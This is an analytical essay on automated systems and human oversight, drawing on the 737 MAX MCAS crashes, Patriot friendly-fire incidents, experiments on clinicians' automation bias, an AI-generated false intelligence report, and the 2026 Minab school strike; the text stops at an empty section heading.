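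Boeing's main safeguard against a false activation was the crew. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. It rated a false activation as less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated false activations in a flight simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

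On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had given a false high reading, and the flight-control software MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots took more than three seconds to respond, and Indonesian investigators concluded that they did not understand what was happening or know how to resolve it. The investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) examined Boeing's assumptions about how soon a crew would recognise such a fault, how they would react, and how much work they would face.

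In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that pilots were also uninformed about MCAS and that Boeing had rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light. An alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors' readings differed was not working either.

After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive and Boeing sent a message to airlines, but the MAX kept flying with the same MCAS. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died while recovering bodies from the first.

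Boeing later announced that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, that it would activate only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots would always be able to override it with the control column. All three changes reduce the software's authority. Boeing also promised better manuals and training. It said the software changes would prevent such an accident from ever happening again. As the manufacturer, Boeing has an interest in making that claim, but the changes do address how this fault caused harm.

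MCAS was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators also found failings by the airline and the pilots, and the aircraft had technical problems on its previous flight. The House report came from the committee's Democratic staff, who blamed Boeing's management and the FAA's weak oversight as well as the design. But the Indonesian investigators agreed that MCAS relied too heavily on one sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

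Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed. A regulator who approves an automated system with narrow authority needs to review it again when that authority grows.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop").

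Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to mistake for one another. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But operators switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles came too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. After the war, the Army came to rely on automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience.

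Tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, as Hawley (2007) recounts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Developers did not fully fix the problem. They assumed that operators would compensate for it but never tested whether operators could.

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. In *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence summarised the British inquiry's findings on why nobody caught the mistake:

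- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were very broad, so a Tornado descending to land could meet them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered an automatic signal from the battery, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used.
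- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and not to identify false alarms.

The British inquiry found that the crew launched the missile themselves and had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. On either account, the crew formally decided whether to fire, but the software's classification did much to determine their decision. In 2004, the American Forces Press Service reported that US Central Command had found no negligence and had concluded that the crew fired within the rules, in "perceived self-defense".

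Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. The standby setting was a kind of interlock, but the person who controlled it could remove it without realising what would happen.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which the Army later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target, found a US Navy F/A-18, and destroyed it, killing the pilot. (Central Command's summary is a little different. In a press account in the AI Incident Database,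 the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile.)

This time the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. No Patriot fired again during the campaign. The restriction was risky because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get approval, but Hawley notes that, luckily, no more missiles came. Until then, Patriots had engaged all nine of the missiles threatening the areas they defended, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

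The Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many flights, even an error rate of about one in 20,500 sorties meant two aircraft lost. The table shows the results of the same error rate in a hypothetical war with many more missiles and fewer friendly flights, if the Patriot fired at every real missile.

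| | Iraq, 2003 | Invented heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 900 |
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 4,100 |
| Expected shots at friendly aircraft | 2 | 0.2 |
| Share of shots aimed at friendly aircraft | 18% | 0.02% |

Trusting the software would be sensible in the invented war, but it was dangerous in Iraq. The Army used it where real targets were rare, so even without the software getting any worse, mistakes made up a much larger share of its calls to fire.

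The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, fixing the identification system, and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had already urged crews to run the system manually. These changes were hard to make work. When the Army tested upgraded software a few years later, Hawley found that incidents like those of 2003 were still far too common.

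Giving the decision back to people does not guarantee fewer deaths, because people also fire on their own side when no automatic mode is in use. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on friendly jets. Investigators found that the ship was probably not tracking aircraft properly and that its crew had too little training, according to Task & Purpose. In March 2026, a Kuwaiti fighter may have shot down three American F-15Es, but Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relies on unnamed sources, and officials had not confirmed the account.

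### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

Nobody can calculate an accident rate from accident reports alone, because investigators start work only after something goes wrong. They can count the overdoses from the Therac-25, but their reports do not show how many treatments went well.

The Patriot is a partial exception because the military recorded both shots and sorties, though the rate still depends on what one counts. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, but the Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The rate per engagement is more useful to an officer deciding whether to trust a warning, while the rate per observation is a better measure of how often the software makes mistakes.

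These three cases are also a biased sample, since they are famous because people died. Engineers may have given many other systems more authority without anyone being hurt, and some automatic systems, such as those that help aircraft avoid collisions, exist to save lives. The cases are good evidence that unchecked authority can turn a fault into deaths and that experts can miss the danger, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how likely its own software is to cause an accident.

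### From written rules to learned models

All three systems followed rules that engineers wrote, not patterns that an AI model learned from examples. The main lesson still applies to AI because it does not depend on how the software was made. Boeing's reliance on one sensor would have been just as dangerous if a neural network had been reading it, and the Army would still have needed to test its assumption that operators could catch the Patriot's mistakes.

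Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as leaving out a situation the software will face. The Patriot's overly broad missile criteria are an example. Requirements errors are probably an even greater concern with learned models, because developers often cannot write down complete requirements for them, which is one reason they train the models on examples.

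Learned models may be harder to repair than rule-based software. Boeing could write an exact rule limiting MCAS to one activation, and engineers could check that the software followed it. Developers can retrain a model that makes a bad decision, but they may not be able to show that it will never make a similar one. However, Hawley calls the Patriot's rules "brittle" because they handled ambiguous situations badly. A learned model might be better at telling a descending jet from a missile.

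Interlocks can work with either kind of software, since a circuit can cut off a beam when the dose is too high, whatever the cause. They are easiest to build when designers know the dangerous action in advance and it passes through one physical channel. MCAS could move a stabiliser, and the Therac-25 could switch on a beam. An AI agent can often take many more kinds of action, which makes it harder to know what to block.

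## How a machine's advice becomes the decision

Software can determine an outcome even when a person takes the final action, as when a Patriot crew fired on a British jet that the system had classified as a missile. The software's mistakes may do little harm if people weigh its advice against other evidence, but if they nearly always follow it, the system has almost as much control over the outcome as one that acts alone.

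A lot of AI already reaches patients as advice. More than 80% of doctors use AI, according to American Medical Association figures in Digital Health Insights, including 39% who use it for questions about standards of care and 17% for diagnosis.

### From suggestion to outcome

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department assessing a patient with chest pain. She takes a history, examines the patient, and looks at a heart tracing and blood tests. Then she follows her department's guideline and consults a newly acquired AI system for advice on diagnosis and treatment. The decision is formally hers, but the system can shape it at several points.

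One way a system's advice can shape a doctor's decision is by changing what she notices. If it lists two likely diagnoses, she will probably look for signs of those two and may never consider one that isn't listed, such as a tear in the aorta. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information or to think hard about what they have. The effect should be stronger where nobody can look at everything. An intelligence analyst with 10,000 intercepted messages may read only the 50 that software ranks highest, and reading those carefully won't tell her what was in the other 9,950.

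When "low cardiac risk" is already on the screen, the question she is answering also changes, from what is wrong with the patient to whether she has a good enough reason to disagree. The Swedish dispatcher looking at a mark beside one of two patients faces a similar question.

The way advice is presented also matters. A risk score listed alongside blood results may seem just as reliable. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, several researchers expect people to treat medical AI as an authority because of the large database behind it, and to feel compelled to follow it. A chatbot's fluent, confident prose might make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers that plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

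Accepting the system's advice is usually easier than rejecting it. Accepting takes seconds, while rejecting may mean writing down reasons or calling a senior colleague. If each disagreement takes five minutes, a doctor who sees 30 patients and disagrees about a fifth of them loses half an hour of her shift. She may also worry about blame. If a patient dies after she overrides the system, she will probably have to explain herself alone, whereas if she had followed the guideline, she could point to the people who wrote it.

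None of this changes what the system is permitted to do, so an administrator reviewing its permissions would find nothing wrong. Following the advice can also be rational. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and her system is right 95% of the time, she should usually follow it when she can't tell which of them is mistaken. But the 95% describes past performance, and she may keep following the system after it has become much less reliable.

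### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it among people using software that supports clinical decisions. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when a doctor sees a low risk score and sends home a patient who is having a heart attack. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them, as when a doctor leaves two drugs that are dangerous together on a prescription because no warning appeared.

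Errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, have affected medical treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Although the software could not prescribe anything, its error led to unnecessary treatment in 10% of cases, with drugs that control the rhythm or prevent clotting. Drugs that prevent clotting can cause serious bleeding.

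*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that automation bias is more likely when people have a heavy workload, a complex task or little time, and when they trust the system. Various measures can reduce this bias, but none reliably removes it.

Less is known about how often people miss a problem because a machine didn't flag it. In the main experiments on automation bias described below, participants received or could ask for an explicit answer, so the results mostly concern errors of commission. A system that displays a mark only when it detects a problem might cause more errors of omission, because nothing on the screen would remind the doctor to check.

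### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors could cope with an AI system that gradually failed. They asked 48 German-speaking participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

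The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it. But they had edited its recommendations by hand so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten sounds, until every recommendation in the last block was wrong. As a clue that something was badly broken, they also showed participants a picture of a sound from a different recording.

As an illustration, the last column of this table shows how often a doctor who is right about 80% of the sounds would disagree with the AI if her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

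| Block | Correct recommendations | False alarms | Missed abnormalities | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 |

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58.3% of the errors. That is not much better than guessing, since someone who ignored the recordings and tossed a coin would have caught about half.

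Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: doctors with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than doctors alone. In the first block, participants did not meet the first standard because they did not beat the 90% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than doctors without it, so they did not meet the second. The researchers compare both results with *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Performance can fall when a person is added to a good system or when a person is given a bad one.

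Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked explicitly about changes.

The table suggests why a moderate decline is hard to notice. Between the first and second blocks, the AI's error rate quadrupled, but the doctor in the illustration would disagree with it on only about two more sounds. Those two disagreements could easily be a run of difficult cases. She would not know who had been wrong, because each trial ended with the participant's answer and a confidence rating, not with the correct diagnosis. A hospital that tracked a thousand patients would see disagreements rise from 26% to 44%, which is hard to mistake for chance. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect malfunctions.

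The last block, where the same doctor would disagree with the AI on eight sounds out of ten, is harder to explain. Participants may have doubted themselves instead of the AI. Those who answered before seeing the recommendation became less confident in their first answers across the blocks, even though those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Across all participants, average trust was still 3.03 on a five-point scale in the last block, down from 3.40 in the first. The researchers suspect that the 96% figure led participants to question their own judgment, but they call this part of the analysis exploratory.

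### Forming a view before seeing the advice

A popular remedy for automation bias is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a form of *cognitive forcing*. The idea is that people who see the advice first anchor on it and look for evidence that confirms it, whereas people who already have a view can treat the advice as new evidence.

Schlicker and colleagues tested this by randomly dividing participants into two groups of 24. One group saw the AI's recommendation before each heart sound. The other classified the sound unaided, then saw the recommendation and could revise the answer. This second group was no more accurate overall, though the researchers had predicted it would be better at overriding bad advice.

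In the last block, the group that formed a view first did worse, with 52.1% correct compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the advice first. The difference could be due to chance, because the groups were small and individual scores varied a lot. A simple 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points. The result is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, and it does not support the idea that doing so helps.

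The group that answered first also provides the experiment's clearest evidence of effective authority. Its unaided answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. Its final answers were worse because participants who had already done the work expected of a human check changed their correct answers to match incorrect recommendations.

This was a laboratory study of one small part of a diagnosis. The blocks always came in the same order, the decline was unusually steep, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. Hospital doctors are busier and more tired than the participants, and a real malfunction might be subtler, so they could do worse. But they can examine the patient and order another test, which might help them catch errors that a recording alone would not reveal. Requiring an independent answer may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such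 as keeping doctors in practice.

### How far outcomes move with the advice

Moving the Swedish model's mark from one patient to another would test the model's effective authority. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) did something similar with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in this area.

The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

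| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the software's suggestions were good. When the suggestions were wrong, experience made a large difference, though even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A hospital that measured its radiologists' accuracy only when the software was right would not know which of them could catch its mistakes.

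A hospital can't use the study to predict its own catch rate. The study didn't use a real AI product, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate for software a hospital would want to buy. Radiologists might become suspicious of a system that was wrong so often. If so, they would catch an even smaller share of a better product's errors, but this experiment can't establish that.

Inexperienced readers also have the most to gain. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of AI that detects collapsed lungs, cites research from Taiwan in which the most junior readers improved the most with AI. In its own results, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors can benefit too. A hospital that kept the software from junior staff would avoid many errors of commission but lose much of the benefit.

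People outside medicine follow bad advice too. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. They used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to have an obvious but wrong answer. Some participants could choose to consult an AI chatbot and were free to give any answer. Hidden instructions to the chatbot determined whether its answer was right.

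Participants chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without the chatbot when its answers were right and 15 points lower when they were wrong, a difference of 40 points. Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when they had followed its wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgment. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, which is deliberately giving a separate task to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator. People who trusted AI more surrendered more often, as did those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or on enjoyment of effortful thinking.

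The second experiment put participants under time pressure, and the third paid them for correct answers and gave them feedback after each question. The effect persisted in both, although the researchers say that payment and feedback may have partly reduced it. This makes it harder to attribute the results to participants not caring about the answers. But a reasoning puzzle is very different from a decision about a patient, and a doctor usually has relevant training and other evidence.

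Surrendering to a chatbot can still raise average accuracy. If the 25-point gain when the chatbot is right and the 15-point loss when it is wrong stayed the same however often it was right, access to it would improve average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 divided by 40). A chatbot that was right on 90% of questions would raise accuracy by 21 points. This helps explain why people keep following such systems, and why a reviewer who follows one may look excellent until the system fails.

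Shaw and Nave interpret their results as evidence for a "System 3", artificial cognition that operates alongside intuition and deliberation. According to a summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026), they think System 3 now influences decisions as much as the other two do. The experiments don't require such an ambitious theory, because ordinary automation bias also predicts that people will often adopt a machine's wrong answer. The practical concern is the same under either explanation.

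Seeing why a system reached its answer might help a doctor notice a bad reason, but explanations did not significantly reduce the loss in clinicians' accuracy in a JAMA study of systematically biased AI, Suman Pal, a hospital physician who was not involved, told MDedge. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, published on Springer Nature Communities by the researchers who ran another study, also reports that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. It proposes showing physicians how uncertain the advice is and teaching them about a system's limitations before they start using it.

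### The intelligence report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN article based on unnamed sources, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

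According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, the report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

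Four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the error and the use of AI. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

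The chatbot had no formal authority. An analyst chose to use it and circulate its conclusion, and officers planned the operation. But because of its mistake, the officers believed they were deciding how to respond to a ship carrying nuclear components. They could have debated that question carefully without finding out that its premise was false.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in the official format. When people wrote all such reports, the format was at least some evidence that somebody had worked through the material. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the contents, so the format is now much weaker evidence. Officials who knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have examined the report sooner.

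This case warrants caution. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. Human analysts also misread evidence, and nobody knows whether this analyst would have identified the cargo correctly without AI. People caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, though it is unclear from the accounts why they looked again.

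The conditions that allowed the mistake do not seem unusual. Officials said different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different tools and have no shared rules for verifying AI-generated information before an operation. Veteran intelligence officials said AI adds to the pressure on analysts to work quickly, and younger analysts may trust it too readily. The Pentagon plans to make AI available to about 3 million military and civilian personnel.

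### When people reject good advice

People do not always defer to machines. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 study of clinicians, recounts earlier research on *algorithm aversion*, which found that people preferred human decisions even after seeing that an algorithm's were better. But other studies found that non-experts preferred the algorithm's decisions, while experts did not. More recent clinical trials have found persistent automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

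The same people can reject good advice and accept bad advice in a single session. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, nine of the ten recommendations were right, but only 81.5% of participants' answers were correct. Anyone who got one of those nine sounds wrong had rejected good advice, so participants must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the good recommendations, depending on how many people caught the bad one. In the last block, they accepted 42% of the bad recommendations. They had trouble telling which recommendations to trust, so their errors were not simply a matter of too much trust or too little.

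The evidence suggests that people are more likely to follow bad advice if they are inexperienced, overloaded or short of time, or if they have heard that the system is very accurate or seen it perform well. Experts who are confident in their own judgment are more likely to resist the system's advice. This probably helps them catch errors, as it may have helped the very experienced radiologists, but it can also lead them to reject good advice. That may be one reason why machine support did so little for the Copenhagen dispatchers.

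Rejecting good advice adds a cost that the earlier harm formula left out. If p is the machine's error rate, c is the catch rate, and reviewers also overturn a share d of the machine's correct outputs, the total error rate after review is:

p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × d

Even a small d can cause a lot of harm when the machine is usually right. In the invented health service, reviewers who caught half of the machine's errors left 1,000 errors and 10 deaths a year. If they also overturn 1% of its 98,000 correct outputs, they add 980 errors, and deaths rise to about 20, more than the 15 there would be if people decided everything themselves.

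For the same reason, a hospital cannot judge its reviewers by how often they override the machine. Suppose reviewers at this health service overturn 2,000 decisions a year. If those are the 2,000 that the machine got wrong, nobody dies from an error. If the machine was right in all 2,000, the reviewers add 2,000 errors to the 2,000 they missed, and the service ends up with 4,000 errors and 40 deaths at the same override rate.

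## What a human reviewer needs to catch a machine's error

Hospitals and armies often answer worries about a machine's mistakes by promising that a person will make the final decision. How many mistakes that person catches depends on her judgment and on conditions her employer controls. She needs information that doesn't come from the machine, and the competence to interpret it. She also needs enough time, the power to stop the action, and good reason to think nobody will punish her for stopping it.

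The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is probably the best-known example of a human check that worked. In 1983, a computerised early-warning system detected what looked like an American missile launch. Petrov correctly believed the alarm was false and did not alert his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop on nuclear weapons are picturing someone like Petrov. But Keating also calls Petrov's decision risky, and an army can't count on every shift having an officer who will take that kind of risk.

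### Five conditions for a working check

To catch a machine's error, a reviewer needs independent information to compare with the output. Without it, she can only judge whether the output looks plausible, and a wrong answer often does. Adding reviewers may not help. If five people each catch half of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only about 3%. But if they all read the same faulty record, whatever misleads one of them will probably mislead the others.

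*Competence* includes knowing how the machine tends to fail. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven, the US military's main targeting software, correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has changed since then, but a reviewer who knew those figures would have been much more suspicious of a match made through cloud.

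A reviewer also needs the *power to stop the action*. If she can only attach a comment, the strike or treatment goes ahead unless someone with more authority reads the comment in time.

Even a reviewer who has that power may not use it if she expects a penalty. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the machine has mistaken a school for a barracks. She should stop the strike, but in seven out of ten such cases the target will be a barracks. If her superiors count each of those as her mistake, she will soon learn to object only when she is nearly certain the machine is wrong.

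The fifth condition is *time*, and a check works only when all five hold at once. Suppose each condition holds for 80% of the machine's errors, independently of the others. Reviewers would then catch 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the errors, just above the 25% that the invented health service needed to break even. Raising one condition to 100% would increase the catch rate to 41%, but if any condition never held, reviewers would catch nothing. Spending money on better training is therefore wasteful if reviewers can't stop the machine's decisions.

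### How many minutes each decision gets

An employer can check in advance whether reviewers will have enough time:

minutes per decision = reviewers × minutes each one works ÷ decisions

Suppose an army has 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours (720 minutes) a day. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 20 × 720 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes of review, assuming the reviewers take no breaks and attend no meetings. The table shows how much this time shrinks when other conditions change.

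| Situation | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 1,000 targets a day | 14.4 |
| Two reviewers must check every target | 7.2 for each reviewer |
| Half of the targets arrive within two hours | 4.8 during the rush |
| The software proposes 10,000 targets a day | 1.4 |
| The army cuts the staff from 20 to 2 | 1.4 |

If a thorough check takes an hour, a staff of 20 can do 240 a day, and checking all 1,000 targets would take 84 people. Managers could instead give every target five minutes and use the 20 reviewers' remaining 9,400 minutes to check about 156 of them thoroughly. They would have to choose which ones, and the machine's own confidence can be a badly misleading guide. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%, according to Military Times.

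Software often worsens the shortage of review time because it speeds up target proposals more than it speeds up review. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, says that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A commander who judges the software by how many targets it generates has little reason to ask how long reviewers spend on each one.

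The sum gives only an upper limit on how much care reviewers can take. Fourteen minutes is plenty of time to notice a playground in a recent satellite photograph, but a reviewer whose only photograph was taken before the playground was built won't see it, however long they look.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

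Satellite images show that the school was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016, it had its own entrance and a fence separating it from the base, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school also had a website and was active on social media. Anyone could have checked these facts without classified information.

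The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September, though officials involved in the military's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school.

### What the unpublished inquiry reportedly found

The Pentagon has not published its explanation of how the school became a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, ordered an investigation, and investigators reportedly submitted it in April, according to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter signed by 25 senators. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, and as of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The account below therefore depends on unnamed sources, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation.

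The error reportedly began in the main military intelligence database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the database. Analysts looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

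The war's planners then left little time to find such errors. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts rushed to update their records beforehand but did not finish. According to CNN's sources, cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the analysts began with mobile targets and those that posed the greatest threat. Fixed sites like the one in Minab came later, and most went unverified. That order made sense for protecting American forces, but it did not take into account how likely each record was to be wrong.

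CNN's sources also said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged old records for re-verification. A flagged target needed a senior officer's approval before it could go on the list, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of the same report. Commanders approved such targets anyway to save time. If this is accurate, the people with the power to stop the strike had a warning, and a more prominent one might not have changed anything.

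Bloomberg's sources emphasised the military's reliance on the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff turn intelligence into a planned strike. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with the outdated classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to several minutes.

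The officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. It is also unclear how their expectation fits with CNN's report that a targeting platform did flag old records, since the two accounts may concern different software.

Several groups usually review a target, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reported that at Minab, confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. One would expect this if every group relied on the same wrong record. The 2019 note was the independent information they needed, but its author apparently had no way to get it acted on. In a later letter, U.S. senators asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target.

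Specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it, might have seen the Minab site afresh. Nobody from Central Command's team reviewed it, partly because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and partly because of a decision to keep the team out of planning. Bloomberg could not establish whether reviewers would have raised concerns.

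A simple internet search might have been enough to catch the error, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. If each search took five minutes, seven people could check 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift. Central Command's old team would have been large enough to do this. The searches would still miss any school that wasn't online.

### Whether people or software were at fault

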